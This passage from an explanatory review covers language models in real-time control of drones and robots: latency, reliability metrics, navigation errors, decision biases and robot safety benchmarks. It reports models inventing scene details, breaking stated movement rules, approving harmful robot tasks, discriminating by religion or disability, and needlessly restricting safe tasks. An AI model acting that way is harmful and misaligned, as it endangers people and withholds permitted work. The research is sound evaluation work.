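| GLiDE 0.8B | 73.15% | 0.25 s | Conversion software lacked an operation it needs |
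| GLiDE 0.4B | 66.30% | 0.15 s | Board's software could not compile it |

Three of the four decision models beat all eleven small generative models in the test. The best of those eleven, Gemma 3n E4B from 2025, scored 70.20%. H2O came within six points of the 83.55% that Qwen3-235B, a far larger model from 2025, scored in the benchmark's original evaluation. Always answering C would score 25.30%.

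The comparison doesn't show that decision models are inherently better, because the two groups used different prompts, software and numerical precision. The decision models also weren't always faster. Gemma took 0.75 seconds per question, less than H2O, because Michelson and colleagues asked the generative models for a single letter. With such short answers, most of the time presumably goes into processing the question. The list of options also always includes the right answer, which removes a difficulty that a real drone would face.

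Model size does not explain the failures on the board. GLiDE 0.4B was the smallest of the four models, but the conversion software could not turn it into a form the graphics processor could run. Liquid d1 gave the same answers as before on ten trial questions, but its probabilities changed by up to 0.002, twice the tolerance Michelson and colleagues had set beforehand, so they did not continue. H2O contains a data block of about 497 megabytes, and the board's software allocates at most 256 megabytes at a time, so part of the model had to run on the slower main processor. Different conversion software or another board could probably solve some of these problems.

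H2O answered 80 of 100 trial questions correctly on both computers, but its probabilities differed between them by as much as 0.17, so an engineer who had set a threshold on the Mac would have to set it again on the board. The response time of 16.8 seconds is also far too long for anything urgent, since a fixed-wing drone flying at 15 metres per second travels about 250 metres before it gets the answer.

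### Training under a running clock

Developers usually train reasoning models on tasks that pause while the model reasons, so training doesn't teach the models when to stop. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, on Snake and on Frogger, in which the player crosses lanes of traffic. Their versions of both games keep moving while the model reasons. At the hardest setting, the game advances after every 50 tokens the model writes, or about every 0.8 seconds at 64 tokens per second.

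The training has three parts. First, the model practises in the running game, so it is exposed to the consequences of delay. Second, the software inserts each new game state into the model's text while it is still reasoning, so it can revise its decision before acting. Third, the interval between game updates starts at 1,600 tokens and shrinks by about a fifth every 40 training steps until it reaches 50.

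Schneider and colleagues tested the result on a version of Frogger that it had not met in training, in which the player has to cross and return. They counted failures through inaction, such as a car hitting the player while the model reasons, separately from failures through a wrong move. At 50 tokens per update:

| Training | Won | Failed through inaction | Failed through a wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|
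| Game waits for the model | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning before each action | 24.2% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| Running clock, all three parts | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

With a fixed limit, the model made bad decisions instead of late ones. The model trained under time pressure seems to have used its time better, acting quickly when a car was close and reasoning longer when it had more time. At 400 tokens per update, which leaves about six seconds, the fixed limit did just as well (97.2% compared with 94.6%).

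In Snake, practising in the running game by itself raised the average reward at the hardest setting from 0.02 to 0.55, out of a maximum of 1. Adding new states during reasoning raised it only to 0.60 at that speed, and adding the gradual clock raised it to 0.85. On a Snake task the model had not trained on, the full method reached only 0.60.

The evidence comes from one small model in two simple games. Measuring time in tokens also leaves out the time a computer needs to read each new observation, which would be considerable for camera images. Engineers can slow the world down at the start only in a simulator.

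### Deciding before the decision is due

Some machines know in advance when they will need their next decision, so they can request it early. A car, for example, can request its route while approaching a junction. Tan and Fan (2025), in *Thinking While Driving*, tested this with up to 40 simulated cars, each routed by a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. In dense traffic, requesting routes one junction ahead instead of stopping at each junction to ask reduced the average wait from 3.45 seconds to 0.75 and journey time from 42.1 seconds to 35.8.

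In 92% of cases, the model's answer arrived before the car reached the junction. If that share also applied in dense traffic, the cars that had to wait stood still for more than nine seconds on average. A simulated car can wait at a junction without consequences, but on a real road or in the air, engineers would have to decide what the machine does in the remaining 8% of cases. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robots that use language models, finds that researchers rarely specify whether a robot holds still, continues or retreats while its model reasons.

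This method hides latency without reducing action age. The car still acts on traffic information from before the request, so it misses any jam that forms in the meantime. The method also cannot help with unexpected events. Using the model is not always worthwhile either. In light traffic, the journeys took 21.3 seconds with the model and 19.8 seconds with a conventional shortest-path program.

### Several motor commands at a time

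VLAs apply the same idea on a much shorter timescale, since each computation produces a sequence of motor commands. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) describes a robot that executes 20 commands a second from π0.5. If the model needs about 150 milliseconds to compute each sequence, the robot moves for eight steps and then stands still for three.

The robot can avoid the pause by requesting the next sequence while still performing the current one. Eight commands last 400 milliseconds, ample time for a 150-millisecond computation. *CT-VAM* (2026) reports the full 20 commands a second for a vision-action model on a desktop graphics card. On a Jetson Orin NX, a computer that fits on a robot, only 0.6 milliseconds of delay remained per sequence. The robot still has to wait if the computation takes longer than the sequence.

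In the π0.5 example, the robot performs twenty commands a second but makes a new decision, based on new images, only once every eight commands. By Wen and colleagues' formula, its average action age is 6.5 steps, or 325 milliseconds. Computing the next sequence in the background does not change that as long as the robot still performs eight commands per sequence. It can also make the robot jerk, because the new sequence starts from a position that the model saw some steps earlier. *FutureRTC* (2026) addresses this problem. Longer sequences would leave more time for computing, but *When to Switch* (2026) points out that the later commands become unreliable without new images.

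Another solution is to split the model. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), a large part interprets the images and the instruction three to five times a second, and a small part uses the latest interpretation to plan new movements at every control step. The robot reacts to its own position immediately but can respond to a change in the scene a third of a second late or more. The model ran on a server, which added 10 to 15 milliseconds of communication delay.

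*Aero-VPA* (2026) applies command sequences to simulated drones. A program takes velocity commands from the newest sequence and sends them to the PX4 autopilot 100 times a second. In 95% of cases, the program adopted a new sequence within about 45 milliseconds of the camera image. The simulated drone took 240 milliseconds to begin responding to a command, so the model was no longer the main source of delay. However, these figures come from a graphics processor in a data centre, not the small computer the design is meant for. The commands also sometimes stopped for up to 180 milliseconds because a slow decision held up the program that sends them.

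### Which decisions come within reach

None of these methods makes a model suitable for an inner loop that has to react within a few milliseconds. Conventional controllers already do that job well, and Jev's failure with the pendulum suggests that more speed would not be enough.

A model that outputs commands in sequences can control movements that need correcting every few tenths of a second, such as following a slow object or adjusting a drone's velocity in a corridor. This requires a good graphics processor and works only if nothing unexpected happens during a sequence.

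Decision models suit choices that must be made within about one to three seconds and that an engineer can list beforehand, such as whether to brake, hold position or turn back. The safety margin is small, however. The car in the previous section's braking example can stop in time only if the delay is no more than 1.2 seconds. Jev's average latency of 0.5 seconds is short enough, but in Mario one response in twenty took more than 2.6 seconds, and a delay that long would cause a crash. On the small computers tested by Kim and by Michelson and colleagues, decisions took between 2 and 17 seconds, which is fast enough to choose a search pattern but not to avoid a tree. Training models under a running clock might let them do some reasoning when they have about a second to decide, though so far the only evidence for this comes from games.

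A full reasoning model becomes usable when it has ten seconds or more to decide, if the machine knows when the decision is due or can wait safely. Such decisions include routes, search areas and the order of tasks. Between missions, the same model can spend hours improving the rules of a faster one.

Models still cannot handle an unforeseen event that demands both careful reasoning and a response within a second. In such an event, the machine can only do something simple that is probably safe, such as stopping, which gives it time to reason.

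## What mistakes do models make when time is not the problem?

*Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies the mistakes models make without time pressure. It tests models from 2024 and 2025 on navigation problems with no deadline and nothing moving, and runs 100 trials per model on each problem.

### Six navigation tasks

In two of the six tasks, the model receives a map drawn in text characters, with a start, a goal, obstacles and free cells. It must draw a route that moves only up, down, left or right, and list the coordinates. One task shows every cell, while the other includes unknown cells that may or may not be passable. The model can avoid these cells on Map 1, but every route on Map 2 crosses at least one. For Map 2, Han and colleagues accept either a route through an unknown cell or the answer that no route exists if unknown cells are blocked.

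Two tasks use camera images from a short journey. In one, the model infers which way the camera turned, and in the other, it picks which of two images fills a gap in the sequence. The last two tasks use text. One asks the model which way a character faces after a series of turns. The other has it choose one of four directions in a burning building, and the hard version adds that the person's important thesis materials are in the lab.

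These are the success rates in percent:

| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) | Llama 3 8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete map, easy | 100 | 66 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| Complete map, medium | 0 | 93 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Complete map, hard | 0 | 73 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Unknown cells, Map 1 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Unknown cells, Map 2 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
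| Final heading, easy | 99 | 98 | 94 | 98 | 7 |
| Final heading, medium | 72 | 100 | 66 | 82 | 12 |
| Final heading, hard | 42 | 100 | 53 | 100 | 51 |
| Fire evacuation, easy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fire evacuation, hard | 100 | 67 | 98 | 100 | 46 |
| Turn direction from images | 53 | 51 | 50 | 64 | not tested |
| Missing image | 12 | 68 | 54 | 92 | not tested |

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates reasonably consistent with a result. With 100 trials, the interval is 96% to 100% for a perfect score, 86% to 97% for a score of 93, 57% to 76% for 67, and 0% to 4% for 0. Most of the turn-direction scores are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, partly because many models tended to answer "right" whatever the images showed.

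In the map and word tasks, all 100 trials repeat the same map or question, so the intervals cover only the variation between answers to that one problem. Another map of similar difficulty could give a very different score. Difficulty for people also doesn't seem to predict model scores well. GPT-5 did worse on the medium heading question than on the hard one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on the easiest of the three complete maps.

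Nobody seems to have repeated these exact tasks on models from 2026, but several newer tests cover similar skills.

### Five kinds of error

**Loss of spatial structure.** On the medium and hard maps, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o often produced routes that broke off halfway. In a supplementary test, GPT-4o and two Claude models from 2025 had to turn a photograph of a building into a map and plan a robot's route to the back. They often failed to preserve the building's shape or drew the route through obstacles.

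Newer models still have this weakness when they work from images. In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 22.5% of navigation tasks from images alone, 35.5% with a map it had made itself, and 97.1% with a correct map. It evidently plans well when it has accurate information about where things are. An engineer could therefore improve its navigation a lot by giving it a map from conventional mapping software, if the machine has the sensors for it.

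**Models can violate stated constraints.** GPT-5 failed seven of its 100 trials on Map 2. In at least two of those failures, it moved diagonally, which the instructions forbade. A robot that moves diagonally between two obstacles may hit both.

On Map 1, where a detour existed, GPT-5 assumed in every trial that unknown cells were blocked. On Map 2, it kept to that assumption in only 27 of its 93 successful trials, reporting that no route existed. The other 66 successes must have been routes through an unknown cell. Han and colleagues count both answers as correct, but a drone does not have a dependable safety rule if it avoids unknown space when a detour exists and often flies through it when none does.

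Models can find it much easier to reach a goal than to obey the rules along the way. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from 2025, on route puzzles with extra rules. The model reached the end in 85% of puzzles but satisfied all the rules in only 16.0%. A standard shortest-path algorithm that ignored the rules always reached the end and happened to satisfy them all in 6.4%.

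Models sometimes invent details of the situation they are given. In one of its 100 hard evacuation trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the person to a server room that appeared in the answer options but not in the scenario. In the missing-image task, some models chose an option "(c)" when only (a) and (b) existed. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), a test in which models find places in street-level images, includes a case where GPT-5.2 claimed to recognise a landmark that was not there.

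Such errors are hard to catch because the output can look normal. Software can check that "door open, proceed" is a valid command, but it needs a separate sensor to check whether the door is open. The model may also base later decisions on the invented fact.

**Wrong arithmetic or units.** The heading task is arithmetic in disguise. For a character who starts facing north and makes r right turns, l left turns and u U-turns, the final heading in degrees clockwise from north is

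90 × ((r − l + 2u) mod 4).

GPT-5 got the medium question wrong in 18 of 100 trials, though a few lines of code get it right every time. Models also make mistakes with money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model it tested as an airline customer service agent, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 2026.

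A unit error can do as much damage as an arithmetic error. If a model works out a height of 30 feet and passes "30" to an autopilot that expects metres, the drone climbs more than three times as high as intended. Thirty metres is a normal height for a drone, so a simple range check would not catch the error.

**Malformed output.** Llama 3 8B failed every map trial. It marked its path with the wrong symbols and often returned a map with a different shape from the one it was given. Software can easily detect these errors by checking that the map is the right size and uses only permitted symbols. Rejecting an answer helps only if the machine can operate safely without it, as the drone in Sodre and colleagues' tests mostly did.

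### Unfamiliar controls

Models from 2026 handle simple movement much better than their predecessors, but they can fail badly with a device whose function nobody has explained. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested models in 50 mazes viewed from above. The models were given the six possible actions and the goal, but had to find out what each object did. Claude Opus 4.8 hit a wall in 82% of its forward moves, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7% for GPT-6 Astra.

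Even so, Astra solved only 11 mazes and Opus 5.5 only 7. Neither solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch that opens a gate. To use the switch, the model had to stand on it and choose "toggle". Astra instead tried 63 times to pick up the switch, as if it were a key, and both models kept trying to toggle the gate directly, as if it were a door. In Opus 5.5's failed attempts, 59% of its last 30 actions changed nothing.

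The scores were low partly because the set-up was deliberately hard. The models had to infer the result of each action by comparing images. In a preliminary test with three models on other mazes, removing the text description of the current state cut the number of solutions from 27 out of 45 to 5. The study also used only one unfamiliar device and did not compare the models with people. The behaviour would still be worrying in an industrial plant, where a model might keep sending a command to a valve that does not respond to it.

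### What an average hides

Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 84% on the ten map and word problems of Han and colleagues, up from 51% for its predecessor. On the hard evacuation question, however, the success rate fell from 100% to 67%. In 32 of 100 trials, the newer model sent the person to fetch documents instead of to the exit. The two confidence intervals are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the difference, although one question can't show that the newer model is worse at evacuations in general. Because a higher average can hide a loss like this, engineers have to retest any ability they rely on after every update.

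An average can also hide a sudden collapse in performance. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved the easy map in all 100 trials and the medium map in none. An engineer who had tested it only on easy maps would have had no warning. Each level had only one map, so the results don't show which feature of the medium map caused the collapse or how to avoid it.

An overall score can also hide weaker performance under some test conditions. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a navigation test in a virtual world, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9% of all tasks but only 63.6% of those indoors. The indoor routes also differed in other ways, so being indoors may not be the cause. The indoor figure is still more relevant to someone who wants to fly a drone through an office.

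Rare errors matter more in a control loop than in a chat because the model decides so often. A supervisor that decides every ten seconds makes 360 decisions an hour, so a 1% error rate means three or four errors an hour. A model that makes no errors in 100 trials could still have an error rate of 3.6%, or about 13 errors an hour.

The average also counts all errors equally. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of autonomous systems are harmless while a few are catastrophic, and recommends evaluating everything the system does during a task, not just the result. A drone that reaches its destination through a forbidden zone would count as a success if the test recorded only where it landed.

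### The same input, a different outcome

Han and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1, which makes the choice of each token partly random. A model could therefore choose the exit in one trial and the documents in the next, even when asked the same question.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes random sampling, but rounding can still change the probabilities a model computes. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with the large number, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor splits long sums among many parallel units, and the split can depend on the chip, the software version and the server's load. Different computers can therefore compute slightly different probabilities from the same model and input. Michelson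 and colleagues found that converting a model for a smaller computer can change them further.

Small differences can grow over a long task. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-6 Astra could follow written directions through simulated buildings using only a camera. The model attempted the same 100 tasks three times at medium reasoning effort, with an average success rate of 75.7%, and three times at the highest effort, with an average of 81.3%. Both rates were well above earlier results from models with no special training for the task. Across all six runs, the model completed 62 tasks every time, failed 8 every time and had mixed results on the other 30.

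Failed attempts often ended far from the goal. In each run at the highest effort, 10 to 13 attempts ended at least 5 metres away. In one attempt, Astra saw a fireplace and pale seating that resembled the description and reported that it had arrived when it was 14.5 metres from the goal. It completed the same task in the other two runs at that setting. More reasoning raised average performance but did not make Astra more reliable on every task. It failed once at the highest effort on each of three tasks that it had always completed at medium effort.

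Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of variation with a score called outcome consistency. They run each task five times and calculate the share p of successful runs. Princeton University, where they work, gives the corrected formula in its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*:

consistency = (2p − 1)².

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, three give 0.04, and an even split would give 0. The model's score is the average over all tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 0.829 on the airline tasks, so roughly a fifth to a quarter of them had mixed outcomes.

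A model that fails the same tasks every time is easier to manage than one that fails different tasks each time, because engineers can find those tasks in testing and avoid giving them to the model. Rabanser and colleagues also found that models chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied more in the order in which they took them. The order may matter little in customer service, but a drone that enters a room before checking for people is less safe than one that checks first. The number of tokens also varied between runs of the same task, so a model may meet a deadline on one run and miss it on the next.

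### Confidence as a warning

A confidence threshold, like the one described for decision models, prevents errors only if the model has low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, and assessed the ratings in two ways.

The calibration score measures whether the ratings match the success rates. The software sorts the tasks into groups by confidence and calculates

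calibration = 1 − Σ_b (n_b/N) |y_b − c_b|,

where group b contains n_b of the N tasks, y_b is its success rate and c_b its average confidence. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on half the tasks and gets 70% of those right, and reports 60% on the other half and gets 60% right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the score is 0.9.

Discrimination measures whether the model gives higher confidence ratings to the tasks it gets right. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random ratings would score 0.5. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. For example, if it succeeds in 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, its ratings can't be used to identify which decisions to stop.

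Calibration has clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, which consists of general assistant tasks that require web browsing and working with files. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the lowest-confidence answers on the airline tasks, accuracy hardly rose for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. A rule such as "act only above 90%" would therefore have prevented few errors with most of these models. Confidence ratings given after a task also come too late to warn a machine before it acts, and ratings given beforehand could be worse.

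### Is reliability keeping up with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, confidence and robustness into one reliability score. Robustness covers faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. For example, they score robustness to rewording as accuracy with the paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy with the original ones, capped at 1. Models handled technical faults well but differed widely in their response to rewording.

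Princeton researchers concluded that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of new models. Among the 15 models in their tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate model had a discrimination score of only 0.54.

Two of Princeton's result pages, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show how uneven the progress is between two OpenAI models:

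| Airline tasks | GPT-5.2 (2025) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.5 is better on every measure, but its consistency has hardly changed. On GAIA, by contrast, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable overall.

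Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of accuracy, but a model that fails almost every task is very consistent, which weakens the comparison of trends. The least accurate model in the tracker scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one with an accuracy of 50.3% scored 0.55. As a weak model improves, it starts to succeed at some tasks some of the time, which lowers its consistency. This probably explains part of the slow progress, but it matters less for the best models, whose consistency should rise as they approach perfect accuracy.

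In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a straight-line projection would bring reliability to 100% in about three years. They do not expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

Neither benchmark involves a physical machine, and the tests omit the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, but the difference between the benchmarks may still be informative for control. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks, which have fixed tools and clear rules. These tasks are closer to the work of a supervisor that chooses among a few speed limits. Reliability barely improved on GAIA's open-ended tasks, which are closer to a drone's search of an unfamiliar building.

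## Are the decisions biased or unsafe?

An engineer can reduce a model's random errors by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer, but this does not correct a bias, which pushes the answers in the same direction each time. Two kinds of bias matter for control. A model can lean towards certain choices, such as the first option on a list, whatever the situation. It can also treat people unequally because of characteristics such as disability or religion.

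### Leans towards a label, a side or a word

The fastest ways to get a decision from a model have it choose from a list, and the layout of the list can affect its choice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. A software update that lists "stop" before "continue" might likewise change how often a machine stops. An engineer can test for this by presenting the options in different orders, and can average the probabilities over those orders if there is time for the extra calls.

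Some models favour one direction. Han and colleagues suspect that models favoured "right" in the turn-direction task because the word also means "correct". That can't be the whole explanation, because in *Beyond Recognition* (2025) a vision-language model said a toy figure was facing east in 27 of 36 trials, even though the images had compass directions marked on them. *MaRiO* (2026) also reports consistent biases in how models use direction words. A drone with this kind of bias might keep passing obstacles on the same side, even when there is a wall there. Engineers can check for this bias by mirroring the camera image, which should also reverse the model's answer.

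### Leans towards inaction and towards "no"

Researchers test for a bias towards inaction by asking a model about the same choice twice, with the default reversed. Suppose a drone will continue to its landing site unless the model diverts it. In the second version, the autopilot will divert the drone unless the model cancels the diversion. A model that favours diverting should answer "yes" to "Divert?" and "no" to "Cancel the diversion?". If it answers "no" both times, the default determines whether the drone diverts.

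*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested models from 2024 or earlier on paired moral dilemmas of this kind. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did and, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no". The results suggest that training the models as chatbots contributes to both biases.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *OMIT the Action*, using 218 pairs of dilemmas and eight models, most of them from 2025 or earlier. The models chose inaction both times in anywhere from 6.3% of pairs (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2024) to 55.0% (Gemma 3 12B, 2025). Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chose inaction both times in 49.1% of pairs, compared with 11.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Gemini 2.0 Flash more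 often had the opposite problem, intervening both times in 22.7% of pairs. Models have also escalated conflicts in simulated war games.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary decisions. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when it argued from different moral philosophies. On the dilemmas they left out, the average rate was about 12%, compared with 30% on the ones they chose. Choosing inaction also always meant answering "no", so part of the effect may be a preference for that word.

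In a control loop, inaction usually means leaving the current setting in place, which is dangerous for a drone flying towards a closed door. Engineers can reduce the danger by making the default safe, for example by having the drone slow down unless the model tells it to continue. The prompt also affects how strongly a model favours inaction. Lee and colleagues found that letting a model reason before answering reduced this bias on average, while asking for a tentative answer and then for the best argument against it increased the bias.

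### Separating the causes

A "no" can reflect the model's judgement, a preference for the word or a preference for the place where it is printed. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects using 20 moral dilemmas, ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models and 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma has a course of action, and Huang asked the models both whether they approved of it and whether they opposed it. The lean is

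d = P(model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it) − P(model endorses it when "no" endorses it).

A consistent model scores 0, and a model that always answers "no" scores −1. Huang measured d with "yes" printed first (d₁) and with "no" printed first (d₂), which gives

pull of the word = (d₁ + d₂)/2 and pull of the position = (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) with reasoning switched off had a d₁ of −0.91. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last.

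GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) without reasoning looked almost unbiased when answering "yes" or "no", with a score of −0.08. When Huang replaced those words with neutral labels, the model showed a bias of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. An opposite bias towards the word "no" had presumably hidden this in the yes/no version. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one measurable bias. More reasoning reduced many of these biases, including Luna's bias towards affirming, which fell to +0.22, but it also takes time.

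A model's bias towards "yes" or "no" can be safe or dangerous depending on the question. A model that favours "no" will stop a drone too often if the software asks "Is the path clear?" and too rarely if it asks "Is the path blocked?". Engineers can word the question so that the bias leads to the safer action, but they have to measure the bias of each model, because Luna favours "yes" and would need the opposite wording.

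Leans matter most in close decisions. Huang describes the probability of endorsing an action as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where θ is the model's own view of the action from −1 to 1, m is the strength of the lean and s is how gradually the answer changes as θ changes. The sign before m depends on the format of the question. If m and s are both 0.2 and the model is undecided (θ = 0), changing the format moves the probability from 27% to 73%. If the model strongly favours the action (θ = 0.8), it only moves from 95% to 99%. A test made up of easy cases would therefore miss the lean.

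Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had other models identify the choice. Two families of reader models agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. This method avoids bias from option labels and positions, but it needs a longer answer and a second model, so it suits slow supervisory control better than urgent decisions. All of this evidence comes from moral dilemmas. Similar biases seem likely in control systems, since much of the effect comes from the form of the question, but how large they would be is unknown.

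### Unequal treatment of people

Unequal treatment becomes a safety problem when a model decides whom a robot trusts, guards against or rescues. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) audited GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, both now very old. They wrote unfinished sentences about a robot's task, such as assigning someone a low, medium or high rescue priority, and inserted descriptions of people, such as "a blind person". Then they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible endings, assuming that the robot would choose the most probable one. Because only the description changed, it must have caused any difference.

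Mistral rated Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high security risks with a probability of at least 0.7. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in a factory. It almost always chose to ask a non-disabled person rather than a disabled person to cook dinner, whatever the disability. It also predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" person but not for a "Romani" person, though both words refer to the same group.

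In the rescue task, GPT-3.5 gave low priority mainly to people from advantaged groups, including white and non-disabled people. Azeem and colleagues consider this mostly positive because disasters tend to hit disadvantaged groups harder. A rescue service would presumably still want to set priorities by injuries and immediate danger, which the sentence given to the model did not mention.

The audit shows how a description can affect a decision, but not how often this would happen in practice. The model had almost no other information, and details of the actual situation might reduce the effect. Engineers can leave personal characteristics out of a text prompt when the task doesn't require them. This is harder with a vision-language model, which receives an image of the person.

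Newer models still show bias. Xu, Zhu and Yan found significant biases in nine models over 50,400 trials of dilemmas involving protected characteristics (*Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*). Nobody seems to have repeated the robot audit's discrimination tests on models from 2026, so it is unclear how much robots' decisions have improved.

### Openly harmful orders

Azeem and colleagues had four chatbots from December 2023 rate tasks for a robot, running each version of the prompt once. HuggingChat rated ten harmful tasks as acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. All four accepted taking away people's mobility aids without permission. The wording of a task affected the ratings. All four rejected a task labelled as sexual predation, but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

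A model is unsafe for general use on a robot, by the audit's standard, if it gives a single such answer. A model also fails if it rates a harmful task as feasible. That seems too strict, because a robot may well be physically able to steal something, and a model that recognises this has not agreed to do it.

The best models now seldom approve openly harmful orders. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on decisions for robots. The six commercial models each approved at most 0.7% of harmful tasks shown in a single image and 2.5% of those shown in a sequence of images. RoboBrain2.0-7B, an open model from 2025 built for robots, approved 24.8% and 83.5% respectively.

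These figures count only unconditional approval. GPT-6 Astra approved 1.3% of the harmful sequences but failed to refuse 31.6%. It must have chosen another response for the other 30.3%. The options included asking a question and carrying out the task with precautions, which do not make a harmful task acceptable.

### Hazards in ordinary orders

Most orders are well meant, but a model can still choose a dangerous way to carry them out. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot told to toast a sandwich that is in a flammable wrapper. The robot should accept the order but remove the wrapper first.

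Their benchmark contains 942 household scenarios. About 400 involve a hidden hazard of this kind, and the rest involve an openly harmful order. They tested 13 models from 2025 or earlier. For the hidden hazards, the models wrote plans in a formal language that specifies what must be true before each action and what the action changes. A program then carried out each plan step by step in a simple simulation.

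All 13 models accepted every ordinary order, and 12 of them refused at least 82.8% of the harmful ones. Planning was much harder. The best model, o1 (2024), produced a safe and workable plan in 44.75% of scenarios, and GPT-4o (2024) was second with 41.75%. No model with 8 billion parameters or fewer exceeded 8%.

The larger models often correctly identified the conditions for a safe result. GPT-4o named 74.2% of the required conditions for single objects and 86.8% of those for relations between objects. The most common error was leaving out a necessary step, which caused 33.25% of GPT-4o's plans and 34.00% of o1's to fail. Some of these plans may have been unworkable rather than dangerous, because the category covers any missing step that a later action depends on. A further 12.25% of o1's plans failed because of errors in the formal language, which a robot's software could reject before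 anything moved.

### Recognising a hazard and dealing with it

EmbodiSafety separates these two abilities in newer models. It has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images, set in homes, workplaces, factories and public places. For each sequence, the model must choose one of six responses: proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure or call a human. It must also name the hazard and give the next action.

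Suppose a robot is about to hand someone a knife blade first. The model recognises the hazard if it says that the blade points at the person. It deals with the hazard if its next action makes the handover safe, for example by turning the knife round. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-5's judgements with those of human experts, then used GPT-5 to judge the explanations and actions.

These are the results for the sequences, in percent. Each of the first three scores includes the requirements of the one before:

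| Model | Right response | Hazard also right | Action also right | Proceeded when unsafe | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 72.4 | 67.0 | 61.5 | 3.4 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 73.0 | 65.7 | 60.9 | 1.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 72.6 | 65.6 | 57.2 | 7.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 53.9 | 44.1 | 37.0 | 10.2 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (2026) | 54.6 | 40.4 | 26.9 | 22.1 | 22.8 |
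| Qwen3.5-4B (2026) | 36.5 | 20.0 | 13.1 | 23.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (2026) | 20.9 | 13.5 | 7.6 | 75.0 | 10.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 also came first on single images, with a complete score of 56.1%. In the sequences that called for precautions, it chose that response 69.1% of the time. It named the right hazard in 92.9% of those cases, and dealt with the hazard adequately in 79.8% of the cases that remained. Multiplying the three gives

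0.691 × 0.929 × 0.798 = 0.51,

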